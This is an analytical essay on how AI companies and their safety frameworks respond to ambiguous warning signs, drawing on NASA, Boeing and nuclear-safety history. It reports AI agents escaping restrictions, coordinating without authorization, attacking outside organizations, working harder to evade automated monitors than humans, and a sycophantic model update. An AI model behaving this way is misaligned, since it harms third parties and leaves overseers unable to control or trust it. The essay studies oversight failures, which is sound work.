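We should be careful about blaming the on-call staff, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts they had correctly dismissed, and so how strong a signal this one was. The account of May and June also comes only from OpenAI. Forlini reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the agents' behavior, to examine only July 7 to 13. They were therefore not asked to find out whom the team that noticed the problem in May had told, or what answer it got.

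### Pausing unless the alarm is false

After the breach, OpenAI began paging staff at any hour when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts about dangerous behavior. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

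This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened with Columbia. The alert on June 27 was genuine, so staff following the new rule should have paused the evaluation even if they thought the agents' behavior was harmless. Such a rule will interrupt a lot of harmless work. If only one severe alert in 100 is a real danger, pausing every time is still right as long as the harm prevented in that one case is more than 100 times the harm done by a pause. The greater risk is that people tired of false alarms will start dismissing alerts as false out of habit.

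OpenAI is also drawing up rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents. They will specify which teams to involve and who can decide to pause or restart the work. The rules will cover problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors detect. This matters because the earliest known warning came from the team that saw the message board in May.

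OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. According to TNW, METR and Redwood also found that the agents had tried harder to evade automated checks than to avoid humans, which is a good reason to keep taking employees' observations seriously.

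### When the tests look good and the testers are uneasy

OpenAI had already made a public mistake by trusting measurements over its testers' impressions. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's account of the episode, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

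The testers' warning reached the people deciding on the release, so structural secrecy wasn't the problem here. The title of FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) overstates the case, since OpenAI seems to have considered the testers' unease but given it too little weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overriding the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

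OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's release checks did not include a test for it. Good results on the other tests were about equally likely whether or not the update was sycophantic (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so they should not have changed the estimated chance of sycophancy. The favorable A/B tests may even have been evidence of sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose users would prefer a sycophantic update 90% of the time and an ordinary one 60% of the time. Their approval would then be 1.5 times as likely if the update was sycophantic, which makes it a mild warning.

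The testers' unease was vague, though. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, including most of the good ones, a manager learns little from their unease. OpenAI could check how often it predicts problems by recording testers' impressions before every release and comparing them with what happens afterward. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measured results looked good.

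### Who combines the warnings at OpenAI

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. According to the newspaper, OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its planned stock market listing.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report by August 18, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic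 model risks* (2026), and nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team.

TNW gives a reasonable argument for splitting up this work. People can file warnings with a central risk team and forget them, while a specialist who works beside the engineers will hear about problems sooner and can get them fixed. But then no single team sees everything. Jain could still combine the evidence if the three leaders pass on what they have observed. If they send her only their conclusions, she will be in the same position as the chief executive who hears three times that nothing is above the threshold.

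Dividing the work by subject also makes it easier to overlook a danger that doesn't fall under any one subject. OpenAI found that the agents' behavior before the breach didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incidents. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, reviews models' capabilities and safeguards, which is a different job from connecting an odd observation in May with an alert in June.

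Some warnings do reach decision-makers, since OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August. The company has also brought safety closer to the rest of the business. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over from the departing head of safety. That executive should hear about problems from both teams, but will also be responsible for research that a warning might delay.

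### NASA's independent technical authority

After the Columbia accident, the Board recommended keeping those responsibilities apart. It wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers in charge of the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group could approve exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

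An engineering group that controlled waivers and had no responsibility for the launch schedule might have made a difference before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, would not have been able to waive the launch constraint he had imposed six times in a row. Columbia's analysts could have taken their request for pictures of the shuttle to this group.

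NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer in 2005, but soon reorganized it and gave more of the responsibility to engineering managers at its field centers. The best-known test came in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight since the accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam might still come off another part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted the risk to the shuttle, but argued that if foam damaged it, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor maintained their objection but didn't appeal, partly because the crew could take refuge there. The shuttle returned safely.

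The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but his decision was very different from the one about Columbia. The warning reached the top of the agency intact, from people whose job was to give it, and Griffin explained publicly why he was going ahead. He may have been too willing to gamble, but he knew the risk. The authority's engineers could make sure that the administrator heard their objection, but they couldn't stop the launch.

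NASA also had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit on every later flight, so engineers no longer had to prove that they needed pictures. This may have done more than the new authority to address the problem that doomed Columbia. An AI developer could similarly require an outside review whenever agents escape their restrictions, even if no one thinks the escape was serious.

The shuttle's 22 flights without a loss after Columbia are weak evidence that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

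## Safety thresholds revised as models approach them

Executives who hear a warning still need a standard for judging it. Most frontier developers set their own standard in a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. A framework usually includes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

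The idea came from the evaluation group METR, whose *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers specify what level of capability they can handle safely with their current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Developers then commit to these limits before they come under pressure. On Kunda's account, people find reasons for the conclusion they want, and doing so is harder when they have already written down what would change their minds.

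A developer can still avoid acting on its own threshold without openly breaking a promise. It can redefine the threshold, replace the test with opinion, decide that the wording is ambiguous, or weaken the response it promised. Any of these changes may be an honest correction, but having documented reasons for a change doesn't make it safe. NASA had such reasons each time it accepted more damage to the shuttle's seals before the Challenger accident.

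### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied this commitment to a model that became too capable for the company's existing security during training: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is a set of protections meant mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing from stealing or misusing a model.

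Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this promise on February 24. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises a delay if all its leading competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched.

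Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments have come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

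Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

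Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company almost as much. He thinks Anthropic would be making a mistake if it did either alone, because rivals wouldn't follow and the public would probably see it as a false alarm.

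He also believes the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. But his remark suggests that any binding threshold gives people more reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, because they can't change what happens if it has.

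Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than it appeared. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception, in a footnote, to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was stronger. A commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, therefore considers whether Anthropic benefited from people who had relied on its promises.

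Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise they thought Anthropic would probably have broken. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and began publishing regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from rivals, its board must approve the report. But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

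### From tests to opinions

Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work" of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached it, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had made those risks acceptable. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

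The safety report Anthropic released with Opus 4.6, called a system card, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had become too capable for most of the company's automated tests. None of the 16 thought that three months of work on the surrounding tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Some had first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify.

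Following up surprising survey answers is sensible because people misread questions, but checking only the worrying answers skews the result, much as retesting only bad medical results does. Suppose 4 of the 16 employees really think the model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer. Then 3 of the 4 and 3 of the other 12 will say yes. If the company talks only to those six, it will find three worried employees, whereas talking to all 16 would also reveal the fourth, who said no by mistake. Some people may also back down when a colleague questions their answer.

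Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable successor, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, which we would not expect from a company using the survey as an excuse.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, so automating an entry-level researcher no longer triggers anything by itself. The new threshold is the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is how Anthropic had previously defined the next threshold up. Anthropic made the change just as it was becoming hard to say that its models were below the old threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 prompted the change, because Karnofsky had wanted to rewrite the policy for about a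 year.

Anthropic has revised the new threshold twice. In April 2026, it clarified that AI must double the pace of overall progress, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that overall progress must actually speed up. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools only keep it steady, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. That doesn't meet the threshold unless Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

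Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might continue without accelerating. The distinction is fair, but AI tools already account for half of the progress in this example, and that progress could speed up quickly if whatever had been slowing it went away.

In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new version covers only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. A model that gave such a team a lot of help without replacing the specialist could have met the old definition but wouldn't meet the new one. Anthropic broadened another part of the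 definition, which now includes weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, not only those that could do far more. It explained only that the change would "better track the threat model of concern".

### What OpenAI's framework requires

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

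*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. The framework doesn't guarantee the money, time or independence that evaluators would need. It encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones on his own authority, especially if other developers do so. It requests, but does not demand, that a board committee hold him to account.

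If Coggins and colleagues are right, OpenAI could go ahead with a dangerous model without revising its framework. Their analysis covers the framework's wording, but a company may do more than its policy requires, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They also call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is less true now that a California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. She also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework to comply with the law, so the law doesn't require it to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy.

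The first major dispute over OpenAI's framework involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under the framework, this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

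OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the wording and didn't find it ambiguous. Companies do sometimes write rules that don't match their intent, and OpenAI had voluntarily given the model the higher classification. But OpenAI interpreted the wording in its own favor after it had a model to release.

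Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, it doesn't settle what to do when nobody can measure long-range autonomy. If an unmeasured ability counts as absent, the safeguards may never apply. Anthropic took the opposite approach in its 2025 policy, promising to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Anthropic followed it in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections without knowing whether they were necessary.

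Other developers have argued that a rule doesn't apply to a particular model. In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit wasn't meant for coding models. Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had done more. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which tracks possible violations of such policies, so her examples aren't a random sample of what developers do.

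### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish companies that are learning from companies whose standards are drifting. A company that is learning would revise its thresholds in response to new safety information, adding qualifications or strengthening them. A company whose standards are drifting would revise them in response to competitive events, and over time the wording would become more permissive and exceptions for rivals' behavior more entrenched. They haven't carried out this test. The table below makes a rough attempt, using the reasons the companies gave and what was happening at the time.

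| Date | Revision | Reason or circumstances | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces a threshold for self-copying models with a trigger for more testing, adds one for AI research, and broadens its exception for rivals | A year of experience with the policy; concern about careless rivals | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Clearer idea of which abilities need stronger safeguards | Learning |
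| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if rivals release risky systems | Possible releases by rivals | Drift |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | New analysis of threats, in the month it activates ASL-3 | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, raises its AI research threshold and introduces Risk Reports | Rivals, politics and inconclusive tests | Mixed |
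| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, request external reviews and approve the reviewers | No specific event given | Unclear, but stricter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Closer match to the threat it fears | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress | A problem that came up in discussion | Unclear |
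| August 2026 | OpenAI expects staff to pause work after a severe alert unless they can show it is false | The Hugging Face incident | Learning |

Neither learning nor drift explains every entry in the table. The clearest example of learning is OpenAI's new rule on alerts, which is stricter and followed a serious incident, although it isn't part of the Preparedness Framework. The clearest sign of drift is the growing role of rivals in both companies' policies. Anthropic moved this consideration from an emergency exception in 2023 to a broader footnote in 2024 and to the center of its policy in 2026.

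The timing of a policy revision is weak evidence that competition prompted it, because competitive events are so common. If rivals released an important model every two weeks on average, at random times, about 88% of all dates would fall within 30 days after a release. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Even if it had chosen those dates at random, there would be a 37% chance that all eight fell within 30 days after a rival's release.

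A new model also tends to bring competitive pressure and new safety information at the same time. Companies write their own explanations, so they may give a safety argument for a revision they made for commercial reasons. This makes Anthropic's May 2025 revision hard to judge. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one, so sophisticated insiders added little to the risk. That could well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that the standard came into force.

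Comparing revisions with the progress of a company's own models may be more useful, though it can make an honest company look biased. Honest guesses should turn out too strict about as often as too lax, so a company that loosens its thresholds whenever a model comes close to them is probably biased. However, people notice when a threshold is too strict because a model soon reaches it, while no model reaches an overly lax one for years, so nobody has much reason to look at it again. Even a completely honest company would therefore loosen more thresholds than it tightened, and it would leave some dangerously lax ones in place unless it reviewed thresholds that no model had approached.

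Developers do sometimes report that a model has crossed a threshold even when crossing it is costly for them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

### Keeping or changing a bad threshold

Karnofsky defends revisions by arguing that early thresholds were guesses. He helped METR develop the idea of these thresholds in 2023 and says he always expected companies to improve on their first versions. He thinks a rigid promise helps if its author predicted the future correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. People who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

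Anthropic's experience partly supports Karnofsky's view. Its first policy required tests every three months, which the company found led teams to rush them. The policy also pushed the company to protect its models from theft, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result. But he believes Anthropic would never have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate on this, including some with other priorities.

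Whether a company should bind itself to a rule in advance depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose it should stop in 20% of cases. A rule written two years earlier is right 70% of the time, whether the company should stop or continue. Judgment at the time is right in 90% of the cases where the company should continue but, because of commercial pressure, in only 40% of the cases where it should stop. Overall, judgment is right 80% of the time and the rule 70%.

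The rule can still be the better choice, even though it is wrong more often, because it is less likely to let the company continue into danger. The report's first example assigned a loss of 1 to stopping unnecessarily and 19 to continuing into danger. With those figures, the average loss from mistakes is 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 19 = 1.38 under the rule and 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 19 = 2.36 under judgment.

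If there is a 90% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the loss from continuing into danger falls to 1.9. The loss is then about 0.35 under the rule and about 0.31 under judgment, so judgment becomes slightly better. Anthropic's case for version 3.0 therefore depends heavily on its claim about rivals. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic has given up a useful protection against its own bias.

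A company can also correct a bad threshold without changing it for the model that has just reached it. It could apply revisions only to models it hasn't started training, and let an outside body approve urgent exceptions. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have replaced AI R&D-4 in February 2026, but it would have had to keep judging Opus 4.6 by the old threshold. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust can't veto them.

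## How far the evidence shows bias

The changes to safety thresholds could reflect either learning or drift, as could much of the other evidence about AI companies. Outsiders have seen few of these companies' internal records, so the claim that bias delays the companies in recognizing a need to slow down relies heavily on an analogy with organizations that had to open their files after a disaster.

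Barkett and colleagues make this argument at length. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters arose in organizations that shared four conditions: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy, and overseers who had lost their independence.
2. Frontier AI developers share these conditions.
3. Frontier AI developers are therefore prone to the same kind of failure.

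### Do the conditions match?

Three Mile Island gives the weakest support to the claim that the disasters had common causes. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at this Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open, and one reactor partly melted down. The operators saw contradictory readings that their training hadn't prepared them for. Barkett and colleagues blame years of informal workarounds for small anomalies, which kept information from people who could have acted on it.

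The sociologist Charles Perrow had explained the accident differently. According to his normal accident theory, some systems are so complex, and trouble spreads through them so fast, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, even under good managers. Barkett and colleagues call the two explanations complementary. They may be right, but when an accident fits both theories, we can't tell from it which cause mattered more.

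Barkett and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much the disasters had in common. They attribute all four conditions to all three disasters, but also write that the mechanisms "appeared singly in the historical cases". If each disaster had only one of the four, the disasters had no shared cause, and almost any large organization would have at least one of four such common faults. The records of NASA and Boeing support the first claim. NASA had a tight schedule, a misleading record of success and poor communication before it lost Challenger. Boeing had a rival to catch, a weak regulator and a chief project engineer who didn't know about the ten-second test.

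AI companies clearly face strong pressure and weak oversight, since they compete hard, write their own safety rules and choose who tests their models. There is decent evidence of structural secrecy, since one OpenAI team saw the message board in May 2026 and others had to rediscover it in June. False confidence is harder to establish. Barkett and colleagues point to the departures of safety researchers and the revisions to safety frameworks, but concede that both are also consistent with organizations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

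Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies know far more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The companies employ large safety teams and publish research on what could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same, though they admit this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically". NASA's history gives their argument some support, since the agency lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan published her book on Challenger.

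### Disasters without a comparison group

Even if AI companies have exactly the same conditions that NASA and Boeing had, we can't tell how much danger that puts them in without knowing how many organizations had those conditions and no disaster.

Suppose 1% of organizations doing hazardous work have a disaster, and investigators find the four conditions in 90% of those. If 90% of the organizations without a disaster also have the conditions, then the conditions don't predict disaster. If only 30% of them do, an organization with the conditions has about a 2.9% chance of disaster, roughly twenty times the 0.14% chance for one without. That difference should matter to anyone running such an organization, even though about 97% of organizations with the conditions don't have a disaster. But someone who reads only disaster reports can't tell these two cases apart, because nine out of ten disasters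 involve the four conditions in both.

Research on high-reliability organizations supplies some of the missing cases. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work under pressure but seldom had serious accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They attributed these safety records to overlapping checks, constant training, and letting whoever knew most decide in an emergency, regardless of rank. Even junior members of a carrier's deck crew could halt flight operations.

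The organizational theorist Karl Weick describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who lost a tool on the flight deck and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent airborne planes to land bases until they found it. The seaman received a commendation at a ceremony the next day. The lost tool was an ambiguous danger signal, since it would probably have done no damage, but the crew accepted a large disruption because of it. People doing hazardous work under pressure evidently don't always explain such signals away.

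But the Berkeley researchers picked organizations for their good records, which is the same flaw as picking them for their failures. They didn't examine whether organizations with worse records also had overlapping checks and constant training. A good record can also come from luck, as NASA's 24 successful flights did.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Perrow's theory. He chose a case that seemed to favor high-reliability theory, the American nuclear arsenal, which had gone through the whole Cold War without an accidental nuclear detonation. He then searched the archives for near misses and found many.

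On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive toward the planes flashing his headlights to stop them. Sagan found other cases in which a safety device created a new danger, and found that the military often learned little from them because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame individuals. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

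We could also read the Duluth incident as a success, since someone did stop the planes. Near misses show that a disaster was possible, but a long series of them is also evidence that the organization was good at catching errors in time. Sagan's evidence therefore doesn't settle how likely a nuclear accident was. His method is still a good model for AI, because he started with an organization that had avoided disaster and looked for signs of how close it had come.

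High-reliability research gives less reason for confidence in AI companies than its aircraft carrier example suggests. Carrier crews launch and land the same types of plane thousands of times, and their mistakes usually show up at once, while a frontier developer trains few flagship models, each different from the last, and may not notice a mistake for months.

### What hindsight does to old warnings

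Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students the same short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Students told that one of the other outcomes had occurred also generally rated that outcome as more likely.

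In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave inflated estimates, so people apparently can't set aside what they know just by trying.

Accident investigators have to decide whether people should have taken precautions. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects this judgment by asking participants about a city that could pay someone to watch a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. Of those who judged the question in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. When others were told that the city had decided not to pay and that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Warning participants about hindsight didn't reduce the effect.

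Suppose an AI company's staff had good reason to put a danger at 4%, just under the 5% threshold in the earlier example. Fischhoff's students who knew the outcome gave odds about 2.6 times as high as those who didn't. A later investigator who inflated the odds by the same factor would think the danger had been almost 10%, and would conclude that the company ignored a clear warning when it had made the right decision on the evidence it had. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies, so 2.6 is only an illustration.

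Documents from before a disaster, such as Boisjoly's written warning and Boeing's record of the slow simulator test, partly solve this problem because nobody made them up afterwards. But investigators who knew the outcome chose them from files that must also contain worries that came to nothing, and nobody has counted those worries. The experiments on auditors and litigants don't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned people to sides at random and there was no disaster to look back on.

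### Rewards for raising the alarm

People who warn about AI can be biased too. Someone who predicts a disaster may gain attention, donations or a reputation for courage, and can rarely be proved wrong. If nothing happens, the warning may have prevented the disaster, or the disaster may still be coming. Drug regulators also have a reason to favor delay. An official who approves a harmful drug will face an inquiry, but one who delays a useful drug usually won't, because the patients it would have saved don't know who they are.

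Weather forecasts show how incentives can distort predictions. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People complain much more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so forecasters had a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

People could also die because of needless delays to AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense. He argues that models then couldn't plan or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have wasted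 time, yet the people who called for one have faced few consequences for being wrong. But Amodei ran a company that would have had to stop, so he had a stake in the answer too.

Companies sometimes delay a model for what turns out to be little reason. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many people mocked the delay, so needless caution is sometimes noticed.

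A developer that halts at a 5% chance of danger should expect most of its halts to be unnecessary, so a count of unnecessary halts doesn't show that it worries too much. If the chance is exactly 5% each time, about 19 halts out of 20 will be unnecessary, and the developer will still have done no worse than if it had carried on. Evidence of a bias toward alarm would have to include the developer's estimates from before each halt. If it estimated 5% each time and danger turned up in only one case out of 200, it was overestimating.

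### The slowdowns of 2026

The pauses and delays of 2026 offer a rough test of whether AI companies misread ambiguous danger signals. We would expect strongly biased developers to slow down mostly after visible harm, and developers who read the evidence fairly to sometimes slow down before anything has gone wrong.

| Date | Slowdown | What came before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI restored the work piece by piece, under new controls |
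| July and August | Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests of unreleased models and its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organizations | Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off |
| August 7 | OpenAI halts work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules | Preliminary evidence of "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
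| Announced August 18 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28 |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Training resumed on October 1 |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorized tasks in internal tests | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |
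| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | The delay lasts until January at the earliest |

The July responses are only weak evidence of bias, because any sensible company would stop after its agents had attacked another business, whether or not it had been biased before. The stronger evidence is how little OpenAI did about the warnings of May and June. Anthropic's response followed the same pattern, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools at the end of August.

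OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the August slowdown. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. This large overhead may be part of why OpenAI hadn't monitored more of this work before the attack, though the post doesn't say so.

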